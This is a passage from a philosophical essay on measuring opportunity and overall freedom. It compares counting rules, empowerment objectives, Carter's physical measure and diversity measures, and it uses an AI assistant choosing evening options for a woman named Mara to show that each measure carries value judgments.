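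Such a rule also has to do more when we count options than it does in decision theory. A decision theorist can often treat two channels as one outcome, or treat them as two and require Mara to be indifferent between them, with no practical difference. But when we count options, the first approach gives one option and the second gives two. Baccelli and Mongin remark that people who use redescription in decision theory seem to have considered only splitting outcomes, never merging them, but Mara's channels seem to require merging.

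Baccelli and Mongin also discuss two rivals to Broome's rule, which Lara Buchak drew from work by James Dreier and Philip Pettit. The first treats two outcomes as distinct if the person actually prefers one to the other. The second treats them as distinct if they differ in properties she wants or wants to avoid. Baccelli and Mongin doubt that these are really two principles, since the properties a person wants are her reasons for her preferences. But the two rules can lead to different counts of options. If Mara would be equally content with her book or the choir, they are a single option under the first rule, and adding the choir doesn't raise the count. Under the second they are two options, because one offers quiet and the other company, and she likes both.

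If they had to choose among the three rules, Baccelli and Mongin would choose the one about actual preferences. Dreier suggests applying it by asking the person whether she distinguishes the outcomes. The assistant could easily ask Mara whether the channels are different to her. But it would then be finding out what she cares about, and counting options was attractive because the assistant could help her without knowing this.

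### A rule for each theory

Each family of theories suggests its own rule:

- A hedonist would separate two evenings if they would feel different to Mara.
- A desire theorist would separate them if they differ in something she cares about.
- An objective-list theorist would separate them if they realize different goods.

Suppose the assistant could add either six audio recordings about the history of Mara's town, or a concert and a documentary film. The recordings are of two equally entertaining texts, one accurate and one mostly invented, each read by three narrators. Mara only wants something about the town to listen to, and doesn't care about accuracy or voice. The concert and the film would feel different from each other, she wants to see the concert more, and the concert offers beauty while the film offers knowledge.

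| Two evenings are different options if they differ in | Recordings | Concert and film |
|---|---|---|
| How they feel | 6 | 2 |
| The goods they realize | 2 | 2 |
| Something Mara cares about | 1 | 2 |

The recordings win on the first rule, tie on the second and lose on the third. All three rules use the same facts about Mara and involve only counting, but none is neutral, because each ignores differences that matter under another theory.

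The feeling-based rule doesn't always count the most options. An evening with sincere friends and an evening with friends who secretly despise her could feel the same to Mara, and the feeling-based rule would then count them as one option. The desire-based rule would count two if she cares about sincerity, and the list-based rule would count two if real friendship is on the list. Theories within each family can also disagree. A stricter hedonist, who thinks only the amount of pleasure matters, would count all six recordings as one option if they were equally pleasant.

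A designer who wanted to avoid choosing between the theories could treat evenings as different whenever at least one theory does, which gives six against two in the example. A desire theorist would then have to accept that six recordings, all the same to Mara, add more than a concert and a film she distinguishes between. If the designer treats evenings as different only when all the theories do, the result is one against two, which is the desire theorist's count. The designer could also give partial credit for partial differences, but would then have to judge degrees of similarity as well.

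This problem leads Robert Sugden to doubt that opportunity can be measured neutrally. Garnett quotes his argument that a measure must impose some structure on the possible options, and that any structure that isn't arbitrary will rest on assumptions about what people might normally or reasonably want. Sugden concludes that measures of opportunity are "biased against individuality and originality". Garnett replies that how we should understand opportunity depends on why we value it, so we can argue about which measure is best by appealing to those reasons. Carter does this when he defends his physical measure on Mill's grounds.

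Garnett's reply is good for liberals who share Mill's reasons but much less useful to Mara's designer. Hedonists and desire theorists value options for different reasons, so going back to those reasons leads each to a different rule for what counts as one option.

### What a machine can tell apart

In an empowerment objective, what counts as one option depends on how the designer describes states of the world. Mara has 2.81 bits with P and 1.58 with Q if the assistant's model records which channel is on but not which song the choir sings. If the model instead records the song but only whether the television is on, she can reach two distinguishable states with P and fourteen with Q, or 1 bit and 3.81 bits.

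Heitzig and Potham noticed a related problem in their count of goals. They decided against treating each single state as a goal, partly because such goals "would not behave well under world model refinements". To see how this could happen, suppose the leader of Mara's choir now draws the song by lot, and a software update adds the song to the assistant's model.

1. Before the update, "sing in the choir" is one goal that Mara can reach for certain, so it adds 1 to the sum.
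2. After the update there are twelve goals, one for each song, and she has a one in twelve chance of reaching whichever of them she has.
3. With their recommended exponent of 2, the twelve goals together add $12 \times (1/12)^2 = 1/12$.

Leaving aside the discount for delay, the update lowers Mara's power with Q from 1.58 bits to 1.06. Without the choir it would be 1 bit, so the choir now adds almost nothing to her power, although her evening is the same as before. Channel capacity would not change here, because Mara has no influence on the song. It would rise if she could choose the song.

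Heitzig and Potham therefore let a goal be a set of states. "Sing in the choir, whatever the song" covers all twelve states, and Mara can reach it for certain both before and after the update. This solves the technical problem, but somebody now has to decide whether the twelve songs belong to one goal and whether the six channels do. They suggest, among other things, dividing the possible final states into groups and making each group a goal, but choosing the groups is the same task as deciding what counts as one option. Their axiom that a person's power must not depend on which goals she can reach applies only once the list of goals exists.

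The designer might let a machine do the grouping, much as Heitzig and Potham hope to take their goals from language models. A neural network turns each state into a list of numbers, called a representation, and the designer could treat two states as one option when their numbers are nearly the same. Nobody would have to write down which evenings are alike, so the result might seem neutral.

But a network tends to keep the differences that help with its training task and lose the others, so the grouping depends on what its designers trained it to predict. Suppose three networks each give two evenings the same representation if the evenings lead to the same prediction. Suppose also that the choir and the pottery class are free, and that the class still counts as an option for Mara.

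| What the network predicts | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| The picture from a camera in Mara's living room | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Where Mara will be | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Mara's bank balance | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The camera image shows a difference between channels, but it shows the same empty room whether Mara is out singing or making pots, and she looks the same on her phone whichever betting site she uses. Only Q takes her out of the house, and only R changes her balance. Each of P, Q and R therefore comes first for one of the networks, although none of the designers expressed an opinion about how Mara should spend her evening.

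These are crude targets, and a designer could choose one more closely connected to well-being. A network that predicts Mara's mood would group evenings roughly as a hedonist does, while one that predicts her choices would group them more as a desire theorist does. To group them as an objective-list theorist does, a network would probably need examples of friendship and achievement that somebody had labeled. Training a network to predict everything at once doesn't avoid the choice, because a network of limited size has to lose some detail, and which detail it loses depends on how its designers measure its errors.

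Language models learn mainly by predicting text, so they are likely to be best at distinctions that people often write about. This may work well for choirs and television. It is less promising for someone who wants to spend her evenings in a way that hardly anyone has described, since the model may group what she wants with something more common. Sugden's complaint about originality would then apply to the assistant too.

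## Measuring overall freedom without values

A neural network groups outcomes according to what its designers trained it to predict. Physics might provide a less partisan way to group them, since how far an object moves doesn't depend on what anybody cares about. Some philosophers have used this idea to measure *overall freedom*, or how free a person is on the whole rather than whether she is free to do one particular thing. Hillel Steiner opens *How Free* (1983) by observing that people readily call one person freer than another but hesitate when they think about their reasons. Is a dirt farmer in the Appalachians freer than an inmate of a comfortable modern prison? Were the citizens of classical Athens freer than people in a welfare state?

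### Steiner's ratio

Steiner's answer is a fraction. Let $F$ be the number of actions a person is free to perform, and $U$ the number that other people prevent her from performing. Her degree of freedom is

$$\frac{F}{F+U}.$$

If a woman is free to do eight things on a Sunday and her neighbours prevent two others, she scores $8/10 = 0.8$. If the neighbours stop preventing one of these, her score rises to 0.9.

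According to Cote, Steiner includes $U$ because he thinks that adding up only what a person is free to do would confuse freedom with ability. The philosopher Matthew Kramer defends the same point by comparing two people who cannot walk more than 100 metres, one because of a disability and the other because people systematically assault her. He counts only the second as unfree to walk further.

This distinction matters in politics, but it makes the ratio a poor guide for someone who wants to help. Mara can do only one thing in the evening. Suppose the other 12 activities in P, Q and R are out of her reach, but nobody is preventing her from doing them. She then scores $1/(1+0) = 1$, the maximum, so no addition can improve her score. If a hostile landlord is keeping all 12 from her, she scores $1/13$. Her score would rise to $7/13$ with P, $5/13$ with R and $3/13$ with Q, counting the pottery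 class. So her assistant gets either no guidance from the ratio or the same guidance as from counting activities.

It is also debatable whether $U$ is value-free. Schmidt (2013) argues in *Freedom and its Distribution* that a person is unfree to do something, rather than merely unable, only if she would have that freedom in a better distribution that somebody could foreseeably have brought about. On this account, we can't say whether Mara is unfree to attend the pottery class until we judge whether it would be better for somebody to pay for a lift.

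Even if we could agree on $F$ and $U$, we would still need a reason to combine them as Steiner does. He relies on two principles, that people are freer if they can do more and less free if others prevent them from doing more. Cote points out that many other formulas fit these principles. Compare a person who can do eight things and faces two prevented actions with a person who can do only three things but whom nobody prevents from doing anything:

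| Formula | 8 free, 2 prevented | 3 free, 0 prevented |
|---|---|---|
| $F/(F+U)$ | 0.8 | 1 |
| $F-U$ | 6 | 3 |
| $F/(1+U)$ | 2.7 | 3 |
| $F^2/(F+U)$ | 6.4 | 3 |

The second person is freer on the first and third formulas, and the first person is freer on the other two. The last formula comes from Kramer's *The Quality of Freedom* (2003). He squares $F$ because he thinks that what people can do should matter more than what others prevent them from doing. No formula in the table contains an evaluative term, so wanting a value-free measure is no reason to prefer one of them. Kramer's reason for squaring $F$ is a judgement about what matters, and a hedonist who wanted to use his formula would have to ask whether pleasure depends on ability and interference in that proportion.

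### Carter's physical measure

In *A Measure of Freedom* (1999), Ian Carter keeps Steiner's ratio but changes what goes into it. He first has to settle whether different descriptions of what someone does refer to different acts. When a driver puts her arm out of the window to signal a turn, she moves her arm, extends it out of the window and signals. On Alvin Goldman's theory of action, these are different acts. On Donald Davidson's theory, they are one act, a bodily movement, described in several ways. Carter follows Davidson, because otherwise the number of acts available to anybody might be infinite. This removes part of the difficulty about what counts as one option. Giving an evening at the choir twelve names adds nothing to Mara's freedom unless her body could move in twelve different ways.

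Carter weights each act by how much space and time the movement and its foreseeable effects take up, because one person may be able to achieve far more than another with the same movement. If one woman can start an avalanche by clapping her hands and another cannot, the first woman's clap counts for more. When the effects of two acts overlap, Carter counts the overlap only once. Firing a gun with the left hand or the right may send a bullet along the same path, so being able to use either hand adds little. Carter also divides space and time into small cells to keep the number of possible movements finite. Cote doubts that he needs to, because we can measure a volume without dividing it up.

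Carter also counts combinations of actions instead of single ones. Suppose a regime jails its critics. A citizen can criticise the government on Monday or visit her sister on Tuesday, but not both. If we count the acts separately, she is free to do each one. But there are four combinations (neither act, only the criticism, only the visit, or both), and the regime has made the last one impossible. If we give the four equal weight, she scores $3/4$.

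On Carter's measure, the choir would probably add more to Mara's freedom than the television channels would, because going to the choir moves her and her wheelchair across town, while six channels differ only in the light and sound in one room. For the same reason, a drive to an empty car park twice as far away would add more than the choir. The measure also doesn't depend on whether an act's effects are good, so the avalanche adds to the first woman's freedom even if it buries a village.

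Nobody could carry out these measurements, so Carter suggests proxies. One is the market value of a person's possessions and skills, since more money usually makes more actions available. He would multiply this by a score for how much the person has of various types of freedom. Cote sees no reason to multiply the two numbers instead of adding them. He also suspects that the method counts some freedoms twice, because being able to afford a car already affects a person's freedom of movement. A measure that depends so much on wealth would also be open to the objection that Schwartz's socialist had to Rawls's primary goods.

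Carter claims that his measure shows how much freer one person is than another, as well as who is freer. Cote replies that someone with twice another person's income need not be twice as well off, even if only income affects how well off they are. Similarly, he argues, someone who can affect twice as large a region of space and time need not be twice as free. This is a problem for a helper who has to weigh a gain in Mara's freedom against a loss of something else, such as an hour of sleep.

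### Specific and non-specific value

Carter wants a measure of this kind because he distinguishes two ways freedom can be valuable. The *specific value* of a freedom comes from the value of the particular thing it is a freedom to do, such as practising a religion. The *non-specific value* of freedom is the value of having freedom as such, whatever it is a freedom to do. Non-specific value need not be intrinsic. Money, for example, is useful only for what it buys, but we can want more of it before we have any idea what we will buy.

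One of Carter's arguments for non-specific value, which he also uses to defend a value-free measure, starts from the fact that people make mistakes:

1. Our beliefs about what is good for people may be wrong.
2. Freedom is valuable partly for this reason, because a person who is free to do other things can correct the mistake.
3. If we gave more weight to the freedoms we now believe to be valuable, our measure would repeat our mistakes.
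4. So a measure of this part of freedom's value must not presuppose what is good.

Supporters of all three theories of well-being can accept the first premise, but the second holds only if the person is likely to notice the mistake and act on it. Rawls's grass-counter is free to take up mathematics, but he doesn't think he is making a mistake, so an objective-list theorist will not expect his freedom to help him much.

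The third premise is plausible but doesn't establish the conclusion. Uncertainty about what is good is a reason to take several views seriously, but it is compatible with ignoring freedoms that have little value on any of them. A family unsure whether fire or flood is the greater danger will insure against both, but not equally against every event it can describe. Garnett calls someone who would exclude all judgements of specific value an "extreme" anti-perfectionist, and contrasts her with an extreme perfectionist, who counts only the freedoms she believes to be valuable. He thinks that many liberals are somewhere in between, and that the weight they should give to specific value depends on the strength of their reasons for neutrality.

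Carter's other arguments appeal to different kinds of value. He borrows Isaiah Berlin's example of a prisoner who feels joy on his sudden release. Carter says that the prisoner's desire for freedom and his belief that he can now do many things can explain the joy, even if he has no particular one in mind. A hedonist can count the joy as a benefit, but she will also want to know how long it lasts, which cannot be learned from a measure of space and time. Carter also argues that freedom is a necessary part of autonomy. He cites Lawrence Crocker, who lists taking risks, making sacrifices and admitting mistakes among the things an autonomous person must be able to do. Almost any action could be an occasion for one of these, so Carter concludes that autonomy requires freedom in general.

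There are therefore three kinds of non-specific value to consider, and the theories of well-being do not accept all of them:

| Kind of value | Hedonism | Desire theory | Objective-list theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Instrumental:* freedom helps a person get other things that are good for her | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *Constitutive:* freedom is part of something good in itself, such as autonomy | No | If she wants that thing | If that thing is on the list |
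| *Intrinsic:* freedom is good in itself | No | If she wants freedom for its own sake | If freedom is on the list |

Only instrumental value is common to all three, and it provides the weakest support for a physical measure. The comparison with money is misleading here because two people with £100 each can buy the same things from the same shops, whereas two people who can each rearrange the same volume of matter may have very different prospects. For example, one may be able to build a house while the other can only move gravel around a yard.

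### Why physics?

In *Opportunity as a space for individuality*, Robert Sugden (2003) grants that Carter has a coherent measure of changes to the world, but objects that it measures them as a physicist would see them. In a passage that Garnett quotes, he asks why we should prefer this perspective to a biologist's or an artist's. Suppose one person can mow a large lawn and another can pull up the last surviving plant of some species. A physicist might say that the first person can change more, while a biologist would say the second can. A sculptor who removes a gram of marble from the corner of a statue's mouth makes a tiny physical change, but might turn a smile into a sneer.

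His objection to physics is one case of his general complaint that measures of opportunity are biased against originality. An original person may care about a difference that the designers of the measure treated as trivial or never considered.

Carter replies that Sugden has confused value-neutrality with value-independence, and that a measure chosen for Mill's reasons can still be neutral. Garnett thinks this reply probably misses Sugden's point. Sugden has his own reasons for valuing opportunity, so he is unlikely to demand a measure that nobody has any ethical reason to adopt. Garnett reads him as arguing that people who value individuality as Mill did need a measure that is neutral about every conceivable dispute over value, including disputes about ways of life that nobody has invented yet. No measure could be that neutral, so the kind of opportunity they value cannot be measured.

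Garnett still sides with Carter on the main question, because Mill's followers can use their reasons for valuing opportunity to choose a measure of it. He doesn't claim Carter's measure is the best, and he has criticised the physical approach elsewhere. His own ranking would combine the quantity of freedom with its variety and specific value.

Sugden's question is harder to answer when the measure is supposed to track well-being, because none of the three theories measures change as a physicist would. Suppose a new cushion relieves a pain in Mara's back while she reads. The physical change is small, but a hedonist might count it as the largest change in her week. A desire theorist might too, if reading without pain is what Mara most wants.

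### Partly evaluative measures

Kramer accepts that physical extent matters but thinks a measure of overall freedom must also take account of what people are free to do. The usual reason is examples like this one. Two towns each have nine places to cross the road and one religious ceremony. The first town closes four of the crossings, and the second bans the ceremony. If every action has the same physical extent, people in the first town are free to do six things out of ten and score 0.6 on Steiner's ratio, while people in the second town score 0.9. Yet most of us would say that the second town is less free. If the ceremony has a weight of 20 and each crossing has a weight of 1, the scores become $25/29$, or 0.86, for the first town and $9/29$, or 0.31, for the second. Any weight above 4 for the ceremony puts the first town ahead. Kramer also squares the numerator, but this doesn't affect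 which town scores higher, so the reversal is due to the weights.

Garnett lists Kramer among the philosophers who would base these weights on the objectively correct values, while others would use the person's own preferences or those of a reasonable person. Kramer's approach should appeal to an objective-list theorist, but a desire theorist will object if it gives a high score to someone who cares nothing for religion because she is free to attend a religious ceremony.

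One of Carter's two objections to weighting freedoms by their value is that it changes the subject, because having better freedoms isn't the same as having more freedom. Kramer answers that "overall freedom" is ambiguous, and that Carter begs the question by assuming everybody means a pure quantity. Garnett sides with Carter about the word "amount", since having better apples than mine doesn't mean you have more of them. But we can also ask which of us is better placed with respect to apples, and quality may be relevant to that.

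Carter also objects that a partly evaluative measure captures freedom's specific value, when it was meant to capture the non-specific value. Shnayderman (2019), in *Overall Freedom Measurement and Evaluation*, defends the partly evaluative approach by arguing that specific value can be an ingredient of non-specific value. When we measure how much water is in a glass, we also measure how much hydrogen is in it, but only as a constituent of the water. He adds that measuring much more ordinary things also involves evaluation. We can measure food by its calories or by how well it satisfies hunger, and the choice can determine whether a bar of chocolate counts as more food than a plate of boiled potatoes. Shnayderman suggests that we use calories partly because people in rich countries worry more about obesity than about hunger.

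The food example shows that a question about "how much" may have no answer until we know why somebody is asking. But it offers less support to anyone who wants a neutral measure, since a dieter and a starving man need different measures of food. Shnayderman notes that both preference-satisfaction and objectivist views of well-being can be used to argue that more freedom is better, other things being equal. Even if both views support that claim, they will often weight particular freedoms differently.

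### From freedom to benefit

Even if these difficulties can be solved, a value-free measure of overall freedom might not measure anything that is good for Mara on all three theories. *The Importance of Liberty Is Not in Its Value* (Pellegrino 2014) describes two contented Communists in the 1970s. Rose lives in New York and could have been many other things. Vasilij lives in Moscow, where being a Communist is his only option, but he agrees with the Party and never feels coerced. Many people think Rose's life is better because it is freer. A hedonist has to disagree if the two are equally happy, as with the woman whose door was locked without her knowing.

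Pellegrino doesn't think freedom adds value of its own, even in cases like Rose's. He compares a gifted pianist who never chose music with a man who freely drifts from one failed project to the next. The second life is freer, but the first seems better. He also argues that if freedom has value in proportion to its extent, then for any set of options that contains something worth doing, some larger set of entirely pointless options is better. He calls this the "liberal repugnant conclusion". For example, if a worthwhile option is worth 100 in itself and each available option adds 1 for freedom, a set containing only that option is worth 101, but a set of 102 pointless options is worth 102.

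A defender of non-specific value can avoid this conclusion by limiting how much freedom can add. Shnayderman takes the claim that more freedom is better to hold only up to a certain high level. Steiner's ratio also has a limit, since it can't exceed 1, but Kramer's formula has none. A limit prevents pointless options from outweighing everything else, but it gives a hedonist no reason to think those options benefit Mara at all.

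Pellegrino instead treats freedom as an enabling condition. Some actions are valuable only if a person performs them freely, but the freedom adds no value of its own. A desire theorist or an objective-list theorist could accept this for certain goods, such as a friendship that would be worthless if it were forced. A hedonist could accept it only where being forced would spoil the pleasure. On any of these views, how much good Mara's freedom does her depends on what she does with it.

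Carter doesn't offer his measure as a measure of well-being. In the interview *Grounding Equal Freedom* (Carter and Costella 2021), he explains that liberals generally treat freedom as an independent standard of evaluation, not defined in terms of utility or well-being. This independence is useful to citizens who disagree about how to live and want to know whether their state has made them less free. It does not help an assistant that has to choose between a cushion for Mara's back and a drive to an empty car park. The assistant could compare the two by physical extent without any premise about well-being, and it would rank the drive higher. But hedonists, desire theorists and objective-list theorists could all agree that she would be better off with the cushion.

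## Diversity and the judgment that two options are alike

In Pattanaik and Xu's own example against counting, someone who can travel by blue car or by train seems to have more freedom of choice than someone who can travel by blue car or by red car, though both have two options. Lawrence Crocker makes the same point in a passage that Garnett quotes, saying that a person free to be a pitcher or a poet is freer than one free to be a pitcher or a shortstop (another position in baseball).

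Counting options presupposes a judgment about how alike they are, as van Hees (2004) shows in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*. If a new option's contribution depends on how much it differs from the options already there, counting is right only if every two options are equally different. Empowerment has the same problem because it measures entropy. Bervoets and Gravel (2006) point out in *Appraising Diversity with an Ordinal Notion of Similarity* that an entropy index widely used in biology ignores how different the species are. On that index, a world with equal numbers of two kinds of fly scores as high as one with equal numbers of chimpanzees and seahorses.

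### Three measures

The simplest remedy is to count kinds of option. *Similarity of Options and the Measurement of Diversity* (Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu 2002) describes a measure that Pattanaik and Xu proposed in 2000. We first judge each pair of options either similar or not. We then divide the option set into as few groups as possible, with every two options in a group being similar. The set's score is the number of these groups, called *similarity classes*.

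Another measure depends only on the two most different options in a set. Bervoets and Gravel derive it from three axioms. It requires only a ranking of pairs by how different the two options are, so we can say that a train differs more from walking than a bicycle does from a car without saying how much more.

Nehring and Puppe (2002) developed the third measure in *A Theory of Diversity*, thinking mainly of endangered species. They list the attributes that options can have, such as being a mammal, and give each a weight. A set's diversity is the total weight of the attributes found among its members, counting each attribute once however many members share it.

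Suppose two cars of different colours have a dissimilarity of 1, and a car and a train have a dissimilarity of 5. Let the attributes "car" and "train" have a weight of 4 each, and "red" and "blue" a weight of 1 each.

| Set | Similarity classes | Greatest dissimilarity | Sum of attribute weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue car, red car | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Blue car, train | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| Blue car, red car, train | 2 | 5 | 10 |

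All three measures rank the car and the train above the two cars. They differ on whether a red car adds anything for someone who already has the other car and the train.

### Zero, fifteen and thirty degrees

Suppose a woman can set the heating in her room to 0 or 30 degrees, and an engineer adds a setting of 15 degrees. She can now spend the evening there comfortably in a jumper. But the greatest dissimilarity in the set is still 30 degrees. If settings are similar when they are no more than 15 degrees apart, the number of similarity classes stays at two, because 15 can share a class with 0 or with 30. If settings are similar only when they are within 10 degrees, the number rises to three. So whether the new setting raises the number of classes depends on a threshold that somebody has to choose.

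Under the attribute measure, whether the 15-degree setting adds diversity depends on which attributes are counted. If they are "below 20" and "above 10", each with a weight of 1, the old set of 0 and 30 already has both and scores 2, so the new setting adds nothing. If we also count "between 10 and 20", the new setting raises the score to 3. But the 15-degree setting has all three attributes, so it also scores 3 by itself. A woman who could only have 15 degrees would then score higher than one who could choose between 0 and 30. This may be a sensible judgment about which room is better, but it is an odd one about freedom of choice, since the first woman has no choice.

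Bossert and colleagues discuss a further measure that handles the heating better. In outline, we remove the option closest to the others, record its distance from its nearest neighbour, and repeat until one option is left. The score is the sum of these distances. The old set scores 30. Adding an option of 15 degrees raises the score to 45, whereas adding one of 1 degree raises it only to 31. But the measure needs distances that we can meaningfully add up, and Bervoets and Gravel doubt that such numbers exist even in biology. Most biologists would agree that a chimpanzee differs more from a bee than a trout does from a salmon, but probably not that it differs exactly twice as much. The same doubt applies to attribute weights, and to comparisons between a choir and a pottery class.

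### Van Hees's difficulties

Van Hees objects that similarity classes ignore degrees of difference. If a blue train is dissimilar to both a red bus and a glass of red wine, adding the bus to the train counts as much as adding the wine.

Van Hees uses an example about free speech to argue against using the greatest dissimilarity as the measure. Suppose opinions lie on a scale from 0 (far left) to 10 (far right). A country that permits only 0 and 10 ties with one that permits every opinion. Klemisch-Ahlert, whose own measure also depends on the outermost options, accepts this because she thinks a country's freedom of speech depends mainly on the extreme opinions it permits. Van Hees replies that many Western countries permit every position except those on the extreme right. If such a country permits everything from 0 to 8, its greatest dissimilarity is 8, so it scores below a country that permits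 only the two extremes. Bervoets and Gravel suggest breaking ties by comparing the second most dissimilar pairs, but that doesn't help here because 10 and 8 are not tied.

It is natural to respond that a measure should consider how much each new option differs from the whole set. Van Hees shows that this is harder than it sounds. Take the condition that, when we could add either of two options to a set, the more distant one adds more freedom, and equally distant ones add the same. Let an option's distance from a set be its distance from the nearest member. Now consider holidays in Greece that last one, two, three or four weeks:

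1. Start with {1, 4}. Two weeks and three weeks are each one week from the nearest member, so {1, 2, 4} ties with {1, 3, 4}.
2. Start with {3, 4}. One week is further away than two weeks, so {1, 3, 4} beats {2, 3, 4}.
3. By transitivity, {1, 2, 4} beats {2, 3, 4}.
4. But start with {2, 4}. One week and three weeks are each one week from the nearest member, so {1, 2, 4} ties with {2, 3, 4}.

Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other, so no transitive ranking meets the condition. Measuring the diversity an option adds by its average distance from all the existing options causes a different problem. If the existing heating settings are 0 and 30 degrees, a setting of −1 is 16 degrees from them on average and a setting of 15 is only 15, so −1 would add more diversity even though it nearly duplicates 0. Van Hees leaves open that diversity can be measured, and he thinks his results strengthen the case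 for attribute weights and for the step-by-step measure that Bossert and colleagues discuss, which rests on a weaker condition.

### Mara's evening

Suppose the designer of Mara's assistant treats the six television channels as similar to one another, the four betting sites as similar to one another, and every other pair of evenings as dissimilar. Counting her reading, Q then has three similarity classes, while P and R have two each. This reverses the plain count's ranking of P and Q, and is probably closer to what most people would choose for her. But Q leads only because it includes the pottery class, which she cannot get to, and all three sets tie if that option is removed.

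Ranking by the greatest dissimilarity is less favorable to Q, because an evening on which Mara loses her savings may well differ more from an evening with a book than singing or pottery does. In that case, R ranks first.

If diversity is measured by attributes, the result depends on which attributes are listed and how they are weighted. Suppose that reading and television both offer a story, the choir and the pottery class both offer company and a skill, and betting offers excitement. If each attribute has a weight of 1, P scores 1, R scores 2 and Q scores 3. Removing the pottery class from Q would not change its score, because the choir has the same attributes. If excitement has a weight above 2, R scores highest. A designer who gave excitement a weight of 0 because this kind of excitement is bad for Mara would be judging how good the options are as well as how different they are.

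### Where similarity judgments come from

Bossert and colleagues suggest that whether two options are similar is "a matter of objective judgment or social norms". Their example is political parties, which are dissimilar if they differ on important issues such as taxes, education and defence. This works well for parties because people broadly agree about which issues are important, but it still depends on a judgment of importance. Garnett observes that we could also sort careers by their first letters, which would make poets and pitchers alike and shortstops different. We don't, because first letters make no difference to anything people want from a career.

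The three theories of well-being disagree about similarity, much as they disagree about what counts as one option. Suppose Mara could add two of the following three evenings:

- *Bridge* with an old friend, which takes all her concentration.
- A *Portuguese* class, which also takes all her concentration. She wants to go only because her brother's wife is Portuguese and she would like to be closer to her.
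- *Supper* with her brother's wife, which is relaxing, brings them closer and is a chance for friendship.

A hedonist might group bridge with Portuguese because they feel alike, and a desire theorist might group Portuguese with supper because they serve the same desire. For an objective-list theorist who looks for the main good in each evening, bridge and supper both offer friendship, while the class offers knowledge. The three theories give these numbers of similarity classes:

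| Two evenings | By feeling | By desire | By objective good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge and Portuguese | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Portuguese and supper | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Bridge and supper | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Whichever pair of evenings the assistant adds, the two are alike according to one of the three theories. Combining the theories doesn't help the assistant choose a pair, because every pair scores 2 if evenings count as dissimilar when they differ under any one theory, and 1 if they must differ under all three.

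Cote proposes a less partisan test, on which two options are more dissimilar the more likely any given person is to prefer one to the other, or the stronger we expect such preferences to be. As he points out, this doesn't measure how good either option is, but it still measures difference by what people want. If people care whether a coat has a famous label and hardly notice whether it is warm, the label will count as the larger difference, though a hedonist would care more about the warmth.

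### Agreeing about variety while disagreeing about value

A good reply to this worry is that people often classify things the same way even when they disagree completely about their value. Garnett, drawing on work by Rosenbaum and by Dowding and van Hees, compares a choice between two packets of contraceptives with a choice between contraception and abortion. Two people may agree that the second choice offers a wider range but disagree radically about which choice contains the more valuable opportunities. On this view, judgments of similarity depend on interests that nearly everyone shares, even though judgments of value may depend on contested moral views.

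The reply applies well to much of Mara's evening. Adherents of all three theories can agree that six channels showing nearly the same programmes are alike, and that singing in a choir is unlike watching any of them. Garnett also imagines a dictator who at first permits only what he considers valuable, then permits a wide range of other things. The range is wide only by the dictator's standards, but his subjects are still much better able to live in ways he disapproves of.

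The agreement breaks down when the disputed value is also what distinguishes the options. Suppose Mara can already play chess against an opponent she can beat fairly. The assistant could add a chess game against someone who secretly lets her win, or a pub quiz that she can win fairly. The two chess games would feel the same to her, while the quiz would feel noisier and more sociable, so a hedonist will say that the quiz adds more variety. An objective-list theorist who judges these evenings by whether they contain achievement will say that the rigged game adds more, because fair wins at chess and at the quiz are both achievements and a rigged win is not. This theorist may think the rigged win is worthless, but to say so she has to classify it as different from a fair one. The two people in the contraception example disagreed only about which options were valuable, whereas the hedonist and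 the objective-list theorist also disagree about which options are different.

### Washing powder and wine

Ian Carter thinks a value-free measure can avoid these disputes, because the physical extent of a person's freedom already tracks its variety closely. On his account, similar options add little freedom because their effects overlap. For example, a choice of 21 brands of washing powder doesn't offer three times as much freedom as a choice of seven. The first brand enables a person to wash her clothes and to do everything that clean clothes make possible. If a second brand does the same things, it adds only the action of taking a different box off the shelf.

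Matthew Kramer objects that Carter's formula doesn't produce this result. The formula counts combinations of actions, so it counts washing clothes once with buying Persil and again with buying Daz. Carter accepted the objection and said he would rather give up his formula than his argument about diversity.

Garnett argues that even a repaired formula would miss some differences. In Garnett's example, one restaurant offers fifty wines of different varieties at lunch, and another offers fifty merlots at dinner. The bottles, prices and alcohol content are the same. The lunch list is more varied, but drinking a Chianti has much the same physical consequences as drinking a merlot. To rule out the possibility that the varied list would open up more options later, Garnett suggests imagining that both lists are for prisoners choosing a last drink before execution. Carter can't count savouring a Chianti's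 bouquet as a further effect, because on his theory of action it is only another description of drinking the wine.

Cote gives examples of similar options that overlap little and different options that overlap a lot. Two pizzerias at opposite ends of an Italian city occupy different places and have different tables, but eating at one is much like eating at the other. A Thai and a Korean restaurant offer different meals even if they are next door to each other. Cote can also watch a film, mark essays or play chess on the same computer. These activities are very different, though his body does nearly the same thing each time.

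Even if Carter claimed only an approximation, it is useful only if we know when to trust it, and we can't check that without some independent idea of diversity. Shnayderman (2016) argues in *Ian Carter's non-evaluative theory of freedom and diversity* that a non-evaluative theory cannot supply one. He says that diversity seems to depend on how *significantly* options differ, and that significance is a value-based notion. For a hedonist, the wine lists differ in the pleasures they offer, but a desire theorist might see no difference if the diner only wants something red.

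### Garnett's trilemma

These difficulties create a problem for liberals, because each of the following claims is plausible:

1. Liberals have reasons of neutrality to value freedom non-specifically, whatever it is a freedom to do.
2. The non-specific value of a set of freedoms depends on how diverse it is.
3. Judgments of diversity depend on values.

Garnett calls this a potential trilemma. The project seems self-defeating if we value freedom non-specifically to avoid disputes about value, but can't measure freedom without entering those disputes.

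The second claim is the least obvious. A new option is usually worth more to someone who has nothing like it. Being free to eat beans, for example, is worth little to a man who has eaten nothing else for a month. Garnett denies that this is the only reason variety matters, since a collector may value an item more because it closely resembles what she already has. He also thinks that the reasons for neutrality support variety directly. Someone who is sure that a blue car is her best form of transport may be wrong, and a train is better insurance against that mistake than a red car. Similarly, a state that permits only heterosexual marriage, but prints the licences in many fonts, offers many options but very little room to live differently. The number of options alone seems to matter very little, since few people would care whether they could choose from 500 identical cans of Coke or only 50.

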